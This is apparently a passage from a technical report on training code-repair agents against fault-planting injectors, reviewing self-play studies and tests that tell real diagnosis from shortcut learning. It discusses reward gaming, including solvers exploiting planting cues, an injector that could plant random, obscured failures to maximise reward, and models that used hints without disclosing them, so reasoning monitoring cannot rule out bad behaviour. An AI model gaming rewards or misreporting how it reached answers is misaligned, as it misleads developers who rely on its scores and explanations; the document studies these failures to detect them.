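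Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the problem first reduced how often it left sound code alone, from 60.5% of cases with the bug report alone to 47.5%. When the instructions also allowed it to make no change if the problem was gone, the figure rose to 88.5%. But on 150 projects that contained an inadequate repair, the same instructions raised the share of cases where it wrongly made no change from 77% to 94%. A training set therefore needs partly repaired projects as well as sound ones, or the solver may learn to trust any sign that someone has already dealt with the problem.

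Too many sound projects can also teach the solver to give up. Suppose a share *q* of the projects are sound, and the solver repairs a share *r* of the faulty ones when it tries. If it always reports that nothing is wrong, its average reward is *q*. If it always attempts a repair, its average is (1 − *q*) × *r*. Trying is the better policy only if

*q* < *r* / (1 + *r*)

The untrained model in Wu and colleagues' study fully repaired 13.6% of projects with one fault. For a model with that repair rate, sound projects should make up less than 12% of the tasks. At a repair rate of 80%, the limit rises to 44%. A developer can therefore start with about one sound project in ten and add more as the model improves.

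Sound projects also need a believable problem to investigate. If every faulty project comes with a complaint about a low score and no sound project does, the solver can tell them apart from the description. A better task would use the earlier example of a new method that scores slightly below the old one, with ordinary variation between runs causing the gap. To earn the reward, the solver would have to repeat both experiments with several random seeds and show that the gap is within the normal range.

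The format of the final report also affects accuracy. In tests on hardware designs, Mahmud had models trace the design's behaviour and give their reasons before their verdict, instead of after it. Three models became 11 to 16 points more accurate, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. Asking for the same analysis after the verdict did not help.

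## Training the fault planter against the agent

Using several injectors and sham edits makes cues less useful to the solver, but the developer has to choose the injectors and edits before knowing which cues the solver will learn. The developer can also train the injector, rewarding it for faults that the solver fails to repair. Any cue that helps the solver then lowers the injector's reward.

Suppose a solver repairs 90% of the faults that come with a defensive comment and 40% of the others, and the injector's reward is the share of attempts that fail. That reward averages 0.1 for faults with the comment and 0.6 for faults without it, so training makes the comment rarer. In the earlier example, the comment appeared on 60% of planted faults and had a likelihood ratio of 60. If it appears on only 5% of them, the ratio drops to 5, and at 1%, the same rate as on clean sites, the comment is no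 longer evidence of planting. The solver must then diagnose the fault or find another cue, which would lower the injector's reward in the same way.

This works only if the injector can plant an equally good fault without the cue, and if the cue noticeably changes the solve rate. If the solver repairs 90% of faults with or without the comment, the reward doesn't train the injector to leave it out.

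### Early injectors aimed at a model

Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, introduced BugLab, which trains two small neural networks against each other. A selector makes one small change to a Python function, such as using the wrong variable, swapping two arguments or changing an operator. A detector must find the change and undo it. If *L* is the detector's loss (its error on a given bug), the training goal is

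max over selectors, min over detectors, of the average *L* on the bugs the selector chooses

The selector proposes five changes per function, the detector trains on them, and the selector then learns to choose whichever the detector did worst on.

The BugLab detector was barely better at repairing random bugs than a detector trained on randomly chosen changes (69.6% against 69.4%). The gap was wider on 2,374 real bugs (24.2% against 21.2%). Allamanis and colleagues suspect that the selector avoids easy bugs and so pushes the detector towards deeper patterns. The BugLab detector also wrongly flagged sound code more often, correctly classifying only 32.9% of repaired functions as free of bugs, against 47.5%.

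The selector's choices did not resemble real mistakes. Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of its bugs and 11.9% of the real ones, while wrong comparisons made up 7.4% and 17.1%. Allamanis and colleagues call its bugs "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic". Some were not bugs, because they didn't change what the code did. For example, Python's `find` returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns a lower number, so changing `x.find(y) == -1` to `x.find(y) <= -1` has no effect. BugLab never runs the code, so it counts such changes as bugs, and they are the hardest to detect.

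*Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes BugFarm, a bug injector that targets one particular model and needs no training. It measures how much attention the model gives to each statement of a method, that is, the statement's weight in the model's internal representation of the code. A language model then plants bugs only in the statements with the least attention. A repair model fixed 28% of these bugs, compared with 36% and 49% for bugs from two other injectors. The target stays fixed, however. A solver trained on BugFarm's bugs could learn to attend to the statements it used to neglect, and BugFarm would then have to measure the solver's attention again.

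### One model in two roles

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extended the contest between fault planter and repairer to whole software projects. The team, from Meta and two American universities, trained one 32-billion-parameter language model to do both jobs. The two roles share the same weights and differ only in their instructions. The model starts with a container that holds a project and its dependencies, and it has to work out for itself how to run the tests.

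As injector, the model submits five files:

- a patch that plants the fault
- a script that runs a chosen set of tests
- a list of the test files
- a program that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures
- a second patch that deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the fault

The last file imitates a naturally occurring bug that the existing tests missed. The solver receives the project with both patches applied. It also gets the test-weakening patch in reverse, which shows what the repaired program must do and replaces a written description of the problem. To guard against the solver looking up the answer or tampering with the tests, the system deletes the project's version history before the solver starts and restores the original test files before grading.

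A fault becomes a task only if it passes a series of automatic checks. The original project must pass a minimum number of the chosen tests. The fault must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of those tests fail, and weakening the tests must hide some of the failures. Finally, the system restores each changed file on its own, and at least one failing test must then pass. This last check rejects any patch with a file that contributes nothing to the fault, but it also guarantees that every file the injector changed is faulty. A solver that recognised the injector's style could therefore use it to identify faulty files. Sham edits added after the check would remove that guarantee.

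Some of the solver's failures become new tasks. The system can apply a failed repair on top of the planted fault and ask for a repair of the combined result, which Wei and colleagues call a *higher-order bug*. Part of this bug is accidental, because the model was trying to write correct code. In that respect it resembles the bugs that Sonwane and colleagues collected from an agent adding features. Wei and colleagues stop after one layer because further layers would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

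### A reward for faults of the right difficulty

The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on the solve rate *s*, usually measured over eight attempts:

- −1 if the fault fails the checks
- −α if *s* is 0 or 1
- 1 − (1 + α) × *s* otherwise

Wei and colleagues set the penalty α to 0.8.

| Successful attempts out of eight | Solve rate | Injector's reward |
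|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5/8 | −0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.8 |

One success in eight earns the most, but aiming for it is risky. A fault that the solver repairs an eighth of the time on average will defeat all eight attempts in about a third of cases. If *p* is the underlying chance of repair, the average reward is

1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸

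This is only 0.16 when *p* is 1/8. It peaks at 0.37 when *p* is about 0.26 (Wei and colleagues put the best rate at around 0.2) and falls to 0.09 when *p* is 1/2.

On these figures, a reward that penalises unsolved faults discourages cues on easy faults and can encourage them on hard ones. Suppose a defensive comment raises the chance of repair from 25% to 50%. Leaving it out raises the injector's average reward from 0.09 to 0.37, so training would favour omitting it. Now suppose the fault is so obscure that the solver repairs it 2% of the time without the comment and 25% of the time with it. The average reward is then −0.57 without the comment and 0.37 with it, so training would favour keeping the comment.

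### What self-play improved

Over 150 training steps, self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained in the same containers on problems with human-written or human-curated descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks consist of organic problems with written descriptions, a kind of problem the self-play model never saw in training.

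The injector's instructions affected how much the solver learned. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the injector produced one-line changes such as `var = 0` to `var = 1`, and the solver learned the least from these. Telling the injector to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and alternating this with reverting old changes from the project's history worked best. Removing code also leaves a sign of planting, because a solver can learn to look for missing code. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that bugs in public projects do not usually look like unfinished code, which is partly why they added the higher-order bugs.

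Wei and colleagues also trained a model only on repair, using valid and solvable faults saved from earlier self-play runs, with duplicates removed. It did worse than the self-play model. They attribute the difference to the supply of new faults that change with the model during self-play. But the self-play model had also practised planting faults, which involves finding the tests and working out what each part of the project does. A model trained only to plant faults got worse at repair, but planting may have helped when combined with repair practice.

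Another experiment tested the reward for difficulty by removing it. The injector earned 1 for any fault that passed the checks and −1 for any other, regardless of how the solver did. The full reward worked only slightly better, an advantage Wei and colleagues call "largely negligible". They suspect that the solve rate is too noisy a signal. A fault with a true solve rate of 25% will usually produce anything from zero to four successes in eight attempts, with rewards from −0.8 to 0.775, and the injector cannot learn from the number what made the fault hard.

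This result weakens the case for adversarial injectors. The experiment measured repairs of organic bugs and did not count planting artifacts, so the reward may have removed some artifacts without affecting the score. But removing any such artifacts made little difference to how well the agent repaired organic bugs, which is the skill developers want.

### One writer for faulty and clean edits

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon Web Services (AWS), trained code-writing models against models that review their changes. Each writer starts from a change that completes a development task in a real application. It must then either add a security weakness of a given type or make a sham edit, which is similar in size but adds no weakness. Because the same writer produces both kinds of edit from the same starting point, a reviewer gains nothing by recognising who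 wrote a change. A simple classifier given only the size of a change and its number of hunks scored 52.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The writer's reward is

*F* × (1 − *q*)

where *F* is 1 if the change applies, builds, passes the tests, completes its task and matches its label, and 0 otherwise. To check the label, the system runs a working exploit for that type of weakness, which must succeed on a faulty change and fail on a clean one. In the simpler of the study's two settings, *q* is the average confidence of four reviewers in the right verdict. If their confidences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, *q* is 0.7 and the writer earns 0.3. If the program no longer builds, the writer earns nothing. A writer can also earn reward from a clean change that reviewers wrongly distrust, so reviewers cannot do well by flagging everything.

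Pahwa and colleagues tested the reviewers on four applications that were not used in training. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags and the share of clean changes that it accepts.

| How the reviewer trained | Balanced accuracy on unseen applications |
|---|---|
| No training | 55.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.3% |
| Against frozen writers | 60.8% |
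| One writer and one reviewer, both adapting | 61.4% |
| Four writers and four reviewers, all adapting | 64.8% |

Reviewers trained against writers that kept adapting scored 4 points higher than those trained against frozen writers, which fits the idea that a reviewer soon learns all it can from a fixed writer. However, training a single adapting pair did hardly better than training against frozen writers. The best reviewer scored 87.0% on new cases from the application it had trained on, but much of the reviewers' skill did not carry over to other applications.

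The unseen applications still contained planted flaws. Pahwa and colleagues also trained a larger model to search whole projects and tested it on 172 publicly reported flaws that had not been planted. It found 23, compared with 10 after supervised fine-tuning and 7 without training.

### An injector that learned to make faults easier

An injector learns to plant whatever faults its reward favours, and these need not be the hardest ones. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards its injector for faults that can teach the solver something. In an initial trial, each of 63 faults got four repair attempts. All four attempts failed on 47 faults and all four succeeded on 3, so these 50 faults provided no signal for group-relative training.

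Their system therefore adds a second model, a frozen *teacher*. The injector gets a reward of 1 for a valid fault in two cases. In the first, the solver fails every time but the teacher succeeds in at least half its attempts, and the teacher's repairs become examples for supervised fine-tuning. In the second, the solver succeeds only sometimes and the teacher does better, and the fault is used for reinforcement learning.

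Liang and colleagues compared faults from a trained injector with faults from a frozen one, using the same solver and teacher for both.

| | Frozen injector | Trained injector |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the solver repaired every time | 8.7% | 24.0% |
| Faults the teacher repaired every time | 39.1% | 60.0% |
| Faults with mixed solver results on which the teacher did better | 6 of 10 | 9 of 9 |

The faults seemed to get easier after training. The solver's percentages correspond to 2 of 23 faults repaired before training and 6 of 25 after. Chance could explain that difference, but the reward makes an increase plausible. The injector earns nothing for a fault the teacher can't repair, so it can gain by making its faults easier for the teacher. A cue that both models recognise might therefore survive or even spread.

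After two rounds, the solver's score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 27.7% to 31.7%. The same solver reached 29.1% in Liang and colleagues' own version of Self-play SWE-RL. That 1.4-point gain is about the size of the variation between evaluation runs, and much smaller than the 7.8 points Wei and colleagues report. The two groups used different models, and the smaller experiment started from only 101 repaired issues.

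### How the contest can go wrong

Even when the injector makes faults harder, the solver may not learn to diagnose organic ones. Developers have three main safeguards, each for different problems.

| Problem | Validity checks | A population of injectors | Outside test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is harmless or cannot be repaired | Reject most cases | Little help | Shows that the solver has stopped improving |
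| The fault is hard but unlike any organic one | Let it through | Little help if every injector earns reward for difficulty alone | Shows the drift and when to stop |
| The solver knows the injector's habits because they are the same model | No help | Helps if the injectors come from different base models | Shows it if the test faults come from another source |
| The pair goes round in circles or settles on easy faults | No help | Keeps several kinds of fault in play | Shows a flat score while the training reward rises |

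*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much training can depend on validity checks. One model wrote short Python programs and predicted what the programs would print. The check, or *gate*, admitted a program only if it ran and printed the same output twice. With the gate, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under all three reward schemes tried. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four schemes tried. Even a solver rewarded for predicting the true output failed, because the training set filled with programs whose output varied from run to run.

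The equivalent in fault planting is a fault that appears only some of the time. Wei and colleagues point out that an injector could, in theory, make the program fail at random with whatever probability maximizes its reward, and obscure the code so that the solver cannot find the cause. The injector would get its full reward and the solver would learn nothing. Running the tests several times on both versions of the project catches simple random failures, but not a fault designed to look consistent.

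### Strange faults that pass every check

A validity check shows that a fault does damage, but not that anyone would make the same mistake. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this gap in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model both to plant bugs in short Python programs, as the injector, and to repair them, as the solver. The injector was rewarded when the solver fixed a bug in one to three of four attempts. As intended, the injector's bugs became harder during training for a solver held constant. But the model's performance on bugs from other sources rose at first and then fell, especially on bugs that people had written or edited.

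Their remedy, *anchored self-play*, uses a reference set of 900 bugs from outside the self-play. The solver practises on some of them, and the injector gets a bonus when its edits resemble them. A separate model turns each edit into a list of numbers, and the bonus depends on how close those numbers are to those of the five nearest reference edits. The test used four bugs for each of 127 programs: one planted by a person, one model's mistake that a person then edited, and two accidental mistakes by different models.

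| Training | Planted by a person | Model's mistake, edited | Mistakes by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Mistakes by gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| Self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

Anchoring added 7.0 points to the average, with most of the gain on the accidental mistakes, which are the closest to organic faults. Both parts of anchoring were necessary. Practice on the reference bugs alone brought the average to 29.5%, and the similarity bonus alone brought it to 30.9%. Anchoring helped even with only 50 reference bugs.

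The reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs, which makes the method look better than it is. When Choi and colleagues left the models' own mistakes out of the reference set, the solver fixed 11.0% of gpt-oss-20b's mistakes, slightly fewer than with no reference set. A reference set makes the injector's faults more like the ones in the set, so a developer should collect reference faults of the kind the agent will meet in use.

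The injector can also drift into a narrow speciality. Wei and colleagues describe an injector that finds one type of fault and hides it better each time the solver improves. The solve rate stays where the reward is highest, but the solver practises only one skill. They advise basing faults on a wide range of real projects and not training the injector far from its original instructions. This implies that developers should limit how far they train the injector and solver against each other.

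### When both sides share the same habits

In Self-play SWE-RL, the same model plants and repairs faults, so it could find a fault by looking for the line it would have changed, a shortcut that would not help with organic faults. The reward for difficulty should discourage faults that are easy to find this way, but every update to the injector also changes the solver, so the solver may keep up as the injector's habits change.

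Using separate models for the injector and solver does not cure drift. When Choi and colleagues gave the two separate weights, the average under ordinary self-play was 19.6%, compared with 20.9% for shared weights and 29.1% in their main experiment. They conclude that the drift comes from a reward based only on tests. Their two models started as copies of the same one, so they would have begun with the same habits. The comparison therefore does not show whether solvers recognise their own model's faults, and none of the self-play studies described here tested for that.

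Pahwa and colleagues' design offers some protection even when the injector and solver share a base model. If the injector writes both faulty and clean edits, the solver can't identify a fault just by knowing where the injector tends to edit. The solver could still exploit a difference between the faulty and clean edits, such as a type of fault the injector plants often.

### Cycles, collapse and populations

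Training the injector and solver against each other can also produce cycles, in which each side keeps beating the other's latest version but neither makes lasting progress. For example, the solver might learn to look for defensive comments, and the injector might then switch to odd variable names. The solver learns to look for those names and, with no comments left to practise on, forgets to look for comments, so the injector can go back to writing them. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports this kind of cycling in models that write and solve their own reasoning problems. It also warns that problems can look varied while exercising the same few skills.

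A single model that plays both roles can also end up setting itself easy problems, as Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) found in *PopuLoRA* with programming problems. The model's solve rate rose steadily and levelled off, which would look like success to a developer watching only that number. They then trained four problem-setters and four solvers, each a small set of extra weights on one shared base model. Each setter faced a solver, and its reward was the share of the solver's attempts that failed, or zero if all of them did. Solve rates now went up and down, and the range of problems kept growing.

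On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, the population's members averaged 27.0%, compared with 17.3% for the single model. Each member had as much computing power as the single model, so the population used much more.

Training against a population of injectors helps reduce cycling because a solver that forgets an old cue soon meets an injector that still leaves it. Saved copies of earlier injectors serve the same purpose with less compute. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) notes that research on game-playing agents has long used both methods to reduce cycling and collapse. But injectors trained from the same base model may all leave the same cue, and adding more of them would not weaken it.

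In any design, a developer cannot tell from the contest's rewards whether the solver is getting better at diagnosis, because its reward can also rise when it learns a new cue or when the injector stalls. Pahwa and colleagues therefore also tested their models against earlier opponents and an outside attacker. Choi and colleagues chose which version of the solver to keep by testing on 81 separate programs with bugs from all four sources, since the last version was not the best. The developer also needs a final set of outside faults that is used neither to reward the injector nor to choose the version, because either use would tune the solver to those faults.

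## Testing the trained agent, including on faults nobody planted

A developer needs tests that give different results depending on whether a solver has become better at diagnosis or at spotting the injector's work. The table lists five, ordered roughly from least to most resources required.

| Test | If the solver diagnoses faults | If it recognises the injector's work |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the code without changing its behaviour | Solve rate hardly moves | Solve rate drops if the rewrite removes the cue |
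| Move the cue to a harmless line | It still repairs the fault | It edits the harmless line |
| Use an injector the solver has never met | Most of the gain from training remains | Much of the gain disappears |
| Read the solver's record | It tests its answer before naming the fault | It goes to the fault without evidence pointing there |
| Use organic faults | It gains nearly as much as on planted faults | It gains little |

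Many solvers will do some of both and score in between. The untrained model should also take every test, because otherwise a change that makes a task harder for any solver could look like the loss of a shortcut.

### Rewriting the code without changing what it does

A behaviour-preserving rewrite might rename variables, change the layout, or swap the branches of an if/else statement and negate its condition. The fault stays and has the same effect, so a solver that works from the program's behaviour should still find it.

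*Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) used such rewrites to test models that judge whether a function contains a security flaw. The flaws were real rather than planted, so any cues came from how the data was collected. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Version of the code | CodeT5+ | LineVul | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 93.1% | 63.6% |
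| Reformatted in Google's style | 59.2% | 59.0% | 63.5% |
| Comments removed, variables renamed at random | 50.7% | 50.4% | 62.3% |

CodeT5+ and LineVul, language models that read code as text, lost about 35 points when a formatting program changed only the layout. ReVeal, which reads a graph of the program's structure, scored much lower to begin with, but its score barely changed. Training LineVul on uniformly formatted code raised its score on restyled code to about 68% but lowered its score on the original code to 84%.

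The rewrites did far less harm when the task was to find the faulty line in a function already known to be flawed. CodeT5+ ranked the right line first 39% of the time on the original code and 41% to 45% of the time after reformatting. Layout had helped it decide whether a function was flawed, but had not helped it find the flaw. A developer should therefore apply the rewrites to the task the solver will face, since a result on one task may not hold for another.

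Results on how well language models locate faults have changed quickly. In an example from *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the line containing an off-by-one fault in a chess-puzzle program, but missed it after the researchers added a misleading comment and misleading names. Across that study, rewrites caused models to miss 78% of the faults they had previously found. Daxerer and colleagues, working with newer models in late 2026, measured losses of 0 to 1.5 percentage points. They note that the earlier study used much longer programs, averaging 250 lines, and that its 78% figure counts only faults the model had found before the rewrite.

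Results on whole projects fall somewhere in between. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied random mixtures of 14 rewrites to 54 real repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and tested 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. The average solve rate fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest drop. Costs rose by as much as 23% even on tasks the agents solved, so a developer should record costs as well as results.

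A trained solver that loses 20 points when the untrained model loses 2 would stand out clearly against these figures. Three precautions make the comparison fair:

- **Check each pair.** Daxerer and colleagues applied every rewrite to the clean and the faulty program. They kept a pair only if the clean version still passed, the faulty version failed at the same point as before, and restoring the original expression repaired it. Of 3,050 pairs, 3,022 qualified.
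- **Keep the code natural.** Random names remove information that an honest reader needs. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), which offers eight rewrites for Java, has a language model choose new names that suit the context.
- **Remove the version history.** One agent in the study by Mahmud and colleagues looked through the commits, saw that the latest one had introduced the strange code, and restored the previous version. In a planted-fault task, that could undo the fault as well.

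It is also better to run the solver once on each of 20 rewrites than five times on each of four, because, as Mahmud and colleagues show, this gives a more precise average. Even so, 20 runs on each version of a single task can reveal only changes of about 25 points or more, so the developer should average over many tasks.

### Moving the cue to a harmless line

A rewrite may remove several cues at once. To test one particular cue, the developer can take it off the fault and put it on a correct line. In the label example, the faulty line loses its comment, and the line that shuffles the training pictures gains one:

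```
val_labels = (val_labels + 1) % 10
loader = make_loader(train_set, shuffle=True)  # file order is fixed upstream, so this is safe; do not remove
```

A solver that looks for defensive comments would now turn off the shuffling.

The final score can miss this habit, because the solver may edit the marked line, see no improvement and then diagnose the real fault. The developer should therefore note which line the solver edits first. The test also needs a version without any comment, to show how often the solver edits that line anyway. The results might look like this:

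| Solver edits the harmless line first | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No comment on that line | 4% | 5% |
| Comment on that line | 10% | 45% |
| Effect of the comment | 6 points | 40 points |

Training would then have added 34 points to the comment's effect.

Daxerer and colleagues ran something close to this test by accident. Their agents knew that each program contained one planted fault. Some of these faults added or removed a negation, and some of the researchers' rewrites of the programs wrapped correct conditions in two negations that cancel out. After these rewrites, two of the three agents missed faults they had found before. In about 70% of these new errors, the agent blamed a harmless doubly negated condition, although such conditions made up only 4% to 8% of the lines. Encouraging the agents to run the code instead of relying on reading it removed most of the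 errors.

### Testing on an injector the solver has never met

Moving a cue works only for cues the developer has thought of. A *cross-injector test* covers the rest by training the solver on faults from some injectors and testing it on faults from another. The complete version trains one solver on each injector and tests both solvers on both sets. For example, with 100 new tasks from each injector:

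| | Tested on injector A | Tested on injector B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30% | 28% |
| Trained on injector A | 80% | 45% |
| Trained on injector B | 48% | 76% |

Training on A's faults raises the solve rate on B's faults by 17 points, while training on B's faults raises it by 48, so only about a third of the possible gain carries over. Training on B's faults and testing on A's gives a similar result. If both solvers had learned diagnosis, each would do nearly as well on the other's faults as on its own. The 17-point gain has a margin of error of about 13 points, so 100 tasks are enough to see the pattern but not to measure transfer precisely.

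The untrained row shows whether one set is harder. The test projects must be new to both solvers. The two injectors should plant the same types of fault, because a solver that had practised only on label errors would do badly on learning-rate errors even if it had never used a planting artifact. The injectors should also use different methods, so that they are less likely to share a cue.

Existing data could fill part of the table. Sonwane and colleagues trained separate models on bugs from different sources, but they compared the models only on SWE-bench Verified, which would fill one column. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss-20b each add one bug to the same contest programs, using the same prompt and the same five broad types of error. This gives 8,808 programs with bugs planted in closely matched ways. A developer would first have to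 run them, because the validation checked only for syntax and compilation errors, so some of the added bugs may be harmless.

If a second training run is too expensive, the developer can hold back one injector from the start and test a single solver on it. This still shows how much of the gain carries over to the held-out injector, but not how much training on that injector would have achieved.

### Reading the agent's record

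The record of an attempt lists the solver's commands and their outputs. The important thing to check is whether, before naming the fault, the solver ran an experiment that could have ruled out its answer. In the label example, scoring the predictions against the metadata file is such an experiment, because accuracy would have stayed near 1% if the model had learned the wrong numbering. Rerunning the script after deleting the line shows that the edit worked, but it doesn't count because the solver has already chosen its answer by then.

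Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, show how closely such experiments are associated with correct diagnosis. They built simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block any gene and watch the effect on three traits. It then had to name the fault and, separately, restore the organism to health. Repair was much easier than diagnosis. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 but identified the fault in only 55%.

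Across seven models and 420 sessions, the outcome depended heavily on how the agent had tested the component that was really at fault.

| Tests of the true cause before the diagnosis | Sessions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 0% |
| In one direction, such as only raising a gene's activity | 156 | 4% |
| In both directions | 156 | 71% |

This does not prove that two-way tests lead to correct answers, since an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly. But simply running more experiments was not associated with a higher success rate, which was 26% in sessions with more experiments than usual for their model and 29% in the others.

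Agents also often failed to reach a correct diagnosis after gathering the right evidence. When experiments could distinguish between rival explanations, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis. One agent tested a gene in three ways and every result counted against that gene, but the agent still named it 14 experiments later. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a similar failure in chemistry, where an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting the list.

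Gogleva and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to prediction. They gave models a complete experimental record and two possible causes. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when they were also told the result to expect from each cause in every experiment, but 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out those predictions themselves. A developer can make records easier to judge by requiring the solver to write down, before each experiment, what result it expects if its suspected cause is right and what it expects if that cause is wrong. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a format that ties every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. Without that format, an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its stated beliefs.

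A single record can still mislead, because an experiment in it may have made no difference to the answer, and a missing experiment may reflect careful reading. When running code was optional, the strongest agent that Daxerer and colleagues tested ran it in 98% of attempts on rewritten programs, although it found 99.9% of the same faults by reading alone. Another agent ran nothing in 88% of attempts and was still 98% accurate overall. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) reports that agents sometimes diagnosed cloud failures correctly without directly checking the mismatch they blamed. These diagnoses could be sound inferences, lucky guesses or learned habits.

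Records are more informative in bulk. A reader who doesn't know which model produced each record can count how often the solver tested its answer, and the developer can then compare the counts from before and after training. If the solve rate rises while the solver tests its answers less often, it may have learned a shortcut, and the developer should run one of the other tests on it.

### Why the solver's explanation is weak evidence

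A solver may write that it suspected the label-loading code because accuracy was below chance, when it had gone straight to a comment that looked planted. A reward for correct repairs doesn't depend on whether the solver truthfully reports how it found them. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning made models rely more on hints in the question, but they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. A study summarised in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. An admission such as "this comment looks planted" is therefore useful evidence that the solver noticed the planting, but a plausible explanation doesn't show that it diagnosed the fault.

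Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove a more general limit. For any record and answer, there are two possible agents that produce exactly both on the original data but respond differently when the data change, so a judge who sees only the original run cannot tell them apart.

As a remedy, they changed the evidence behind 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, preparing versions of the data that supported the original answer, no answer or a different answer. Agents based on Claude models were right 95% of the time with the original data, but also 83% of the time without any data. An agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed and followed it when it was reversed only 41% of the time. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but still answered "PECAM1" because it was the only option left.

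The same test works on planted faults. In the label example, the developer could leave the suspicious line and its comment in place but supply a metadata file in which every label is one too low, so that adding 1 is correct. A solver that checks the labels will keep the line, while one that relies on the comment will delete the line and break the script.

### Finding organic faults and establishing their causes

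The remaining test uses faults that nobody planted. It is the most direct measure of what the developer wants, but good tasks are hard to collect because someone has to establish the cause of each fault.

| Source | How to establish the cause | What can spoil the task |
|---|---|---|
| Fix commits, the saved changes in which developers repaired a fault | Undo only the repair and check that the symptom returns | The solver may remember the public repair |
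| Reported mismatches between a paper and its code | Confirm the mismatch, then run the code both ways | The solver may remember the paper, and the mismatch may not affect the result |
| Failed runs in a lab's own logs | Rebuild the run, then remove and reinsert the suspected cause | Logs mostly capture failures that somebody noticed |

A fix commit may combine the repair with unrelated tidying, so the developer should undo each part separately. A lab's own logs take more work because they often record a failure without an explanation. Suppose a run reached 71% accuracy when similar runs reach 78%, and an engineer suspects that a library upgrade changed how the program resizes images. If the engineer is right, restoring the old resizing in the failed run should raise accuracy to 78%, and putting the new resizing into a good run should lower it to 71%. The engineer should do both, because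 the old resizing might raise accuracy only by compensating for some other fault. Each version needs runs with several random seeds, since one run could differ by chance.

Published answers need checking too. Among 193 questions in a biology benchmark, Zhang and Li found only 22 that could be answered by computing a simple statistic from the supplied data. The data did not support the benchmark's own answer to four of those 22.

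Organic faults look easier to diagnose than they are if the model has memorised them. The safest test faults come from private logs or date from after the model's training data ends. For older faults, the developer can ask the solver for the answer without giving it the project. A correct answer suggests that the solver remembered or guessed it. Disguising names also helps. When Zhang and Li hid gene names in ten of their tasks, agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%.

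Selection is harder to correct, because every step of collection favours certain faults. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) looked for cases where a paper's code differs from the paper's description. A language model picked out 232 of 10,636 problem reports on GitHub, and people accepted 59. Another 65 cases came from 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce published work. Two language models then checked all the cases, with people settling disagreements, and 92 remained. This process favours mismatches that somebody reported and that a checker could confirm from the text. It leaves out ordinary bugs by design, and nearly all the cases are from computer science.

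### Scores on planted and real mismatches

For comparison, Baumgärtner and Gurevych had GPT-5 plant 543 mismatches in the code of other papers. The next table shows the share of these mismatches that several models found when given the paper and the code.

| Model | Real (92) | Planted by GPT-5 (543) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% | 28.7 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% | 17.6 points |
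| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% | 9.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 48.4% | 9.3 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.3% | 44.0% | 2.7 points |

GPT-5 found more of its own planted mismatches than any other model did, but it was not the best on real ones. The hardest mismatches to spot, where the code contains a step that the paper omits, make up about 12% of the planted set and 32% of the real one. If GPT-5 did as well on each type as it does overall, this difference in mix would account for only about 3 points of its 29-point gap between the two sets.

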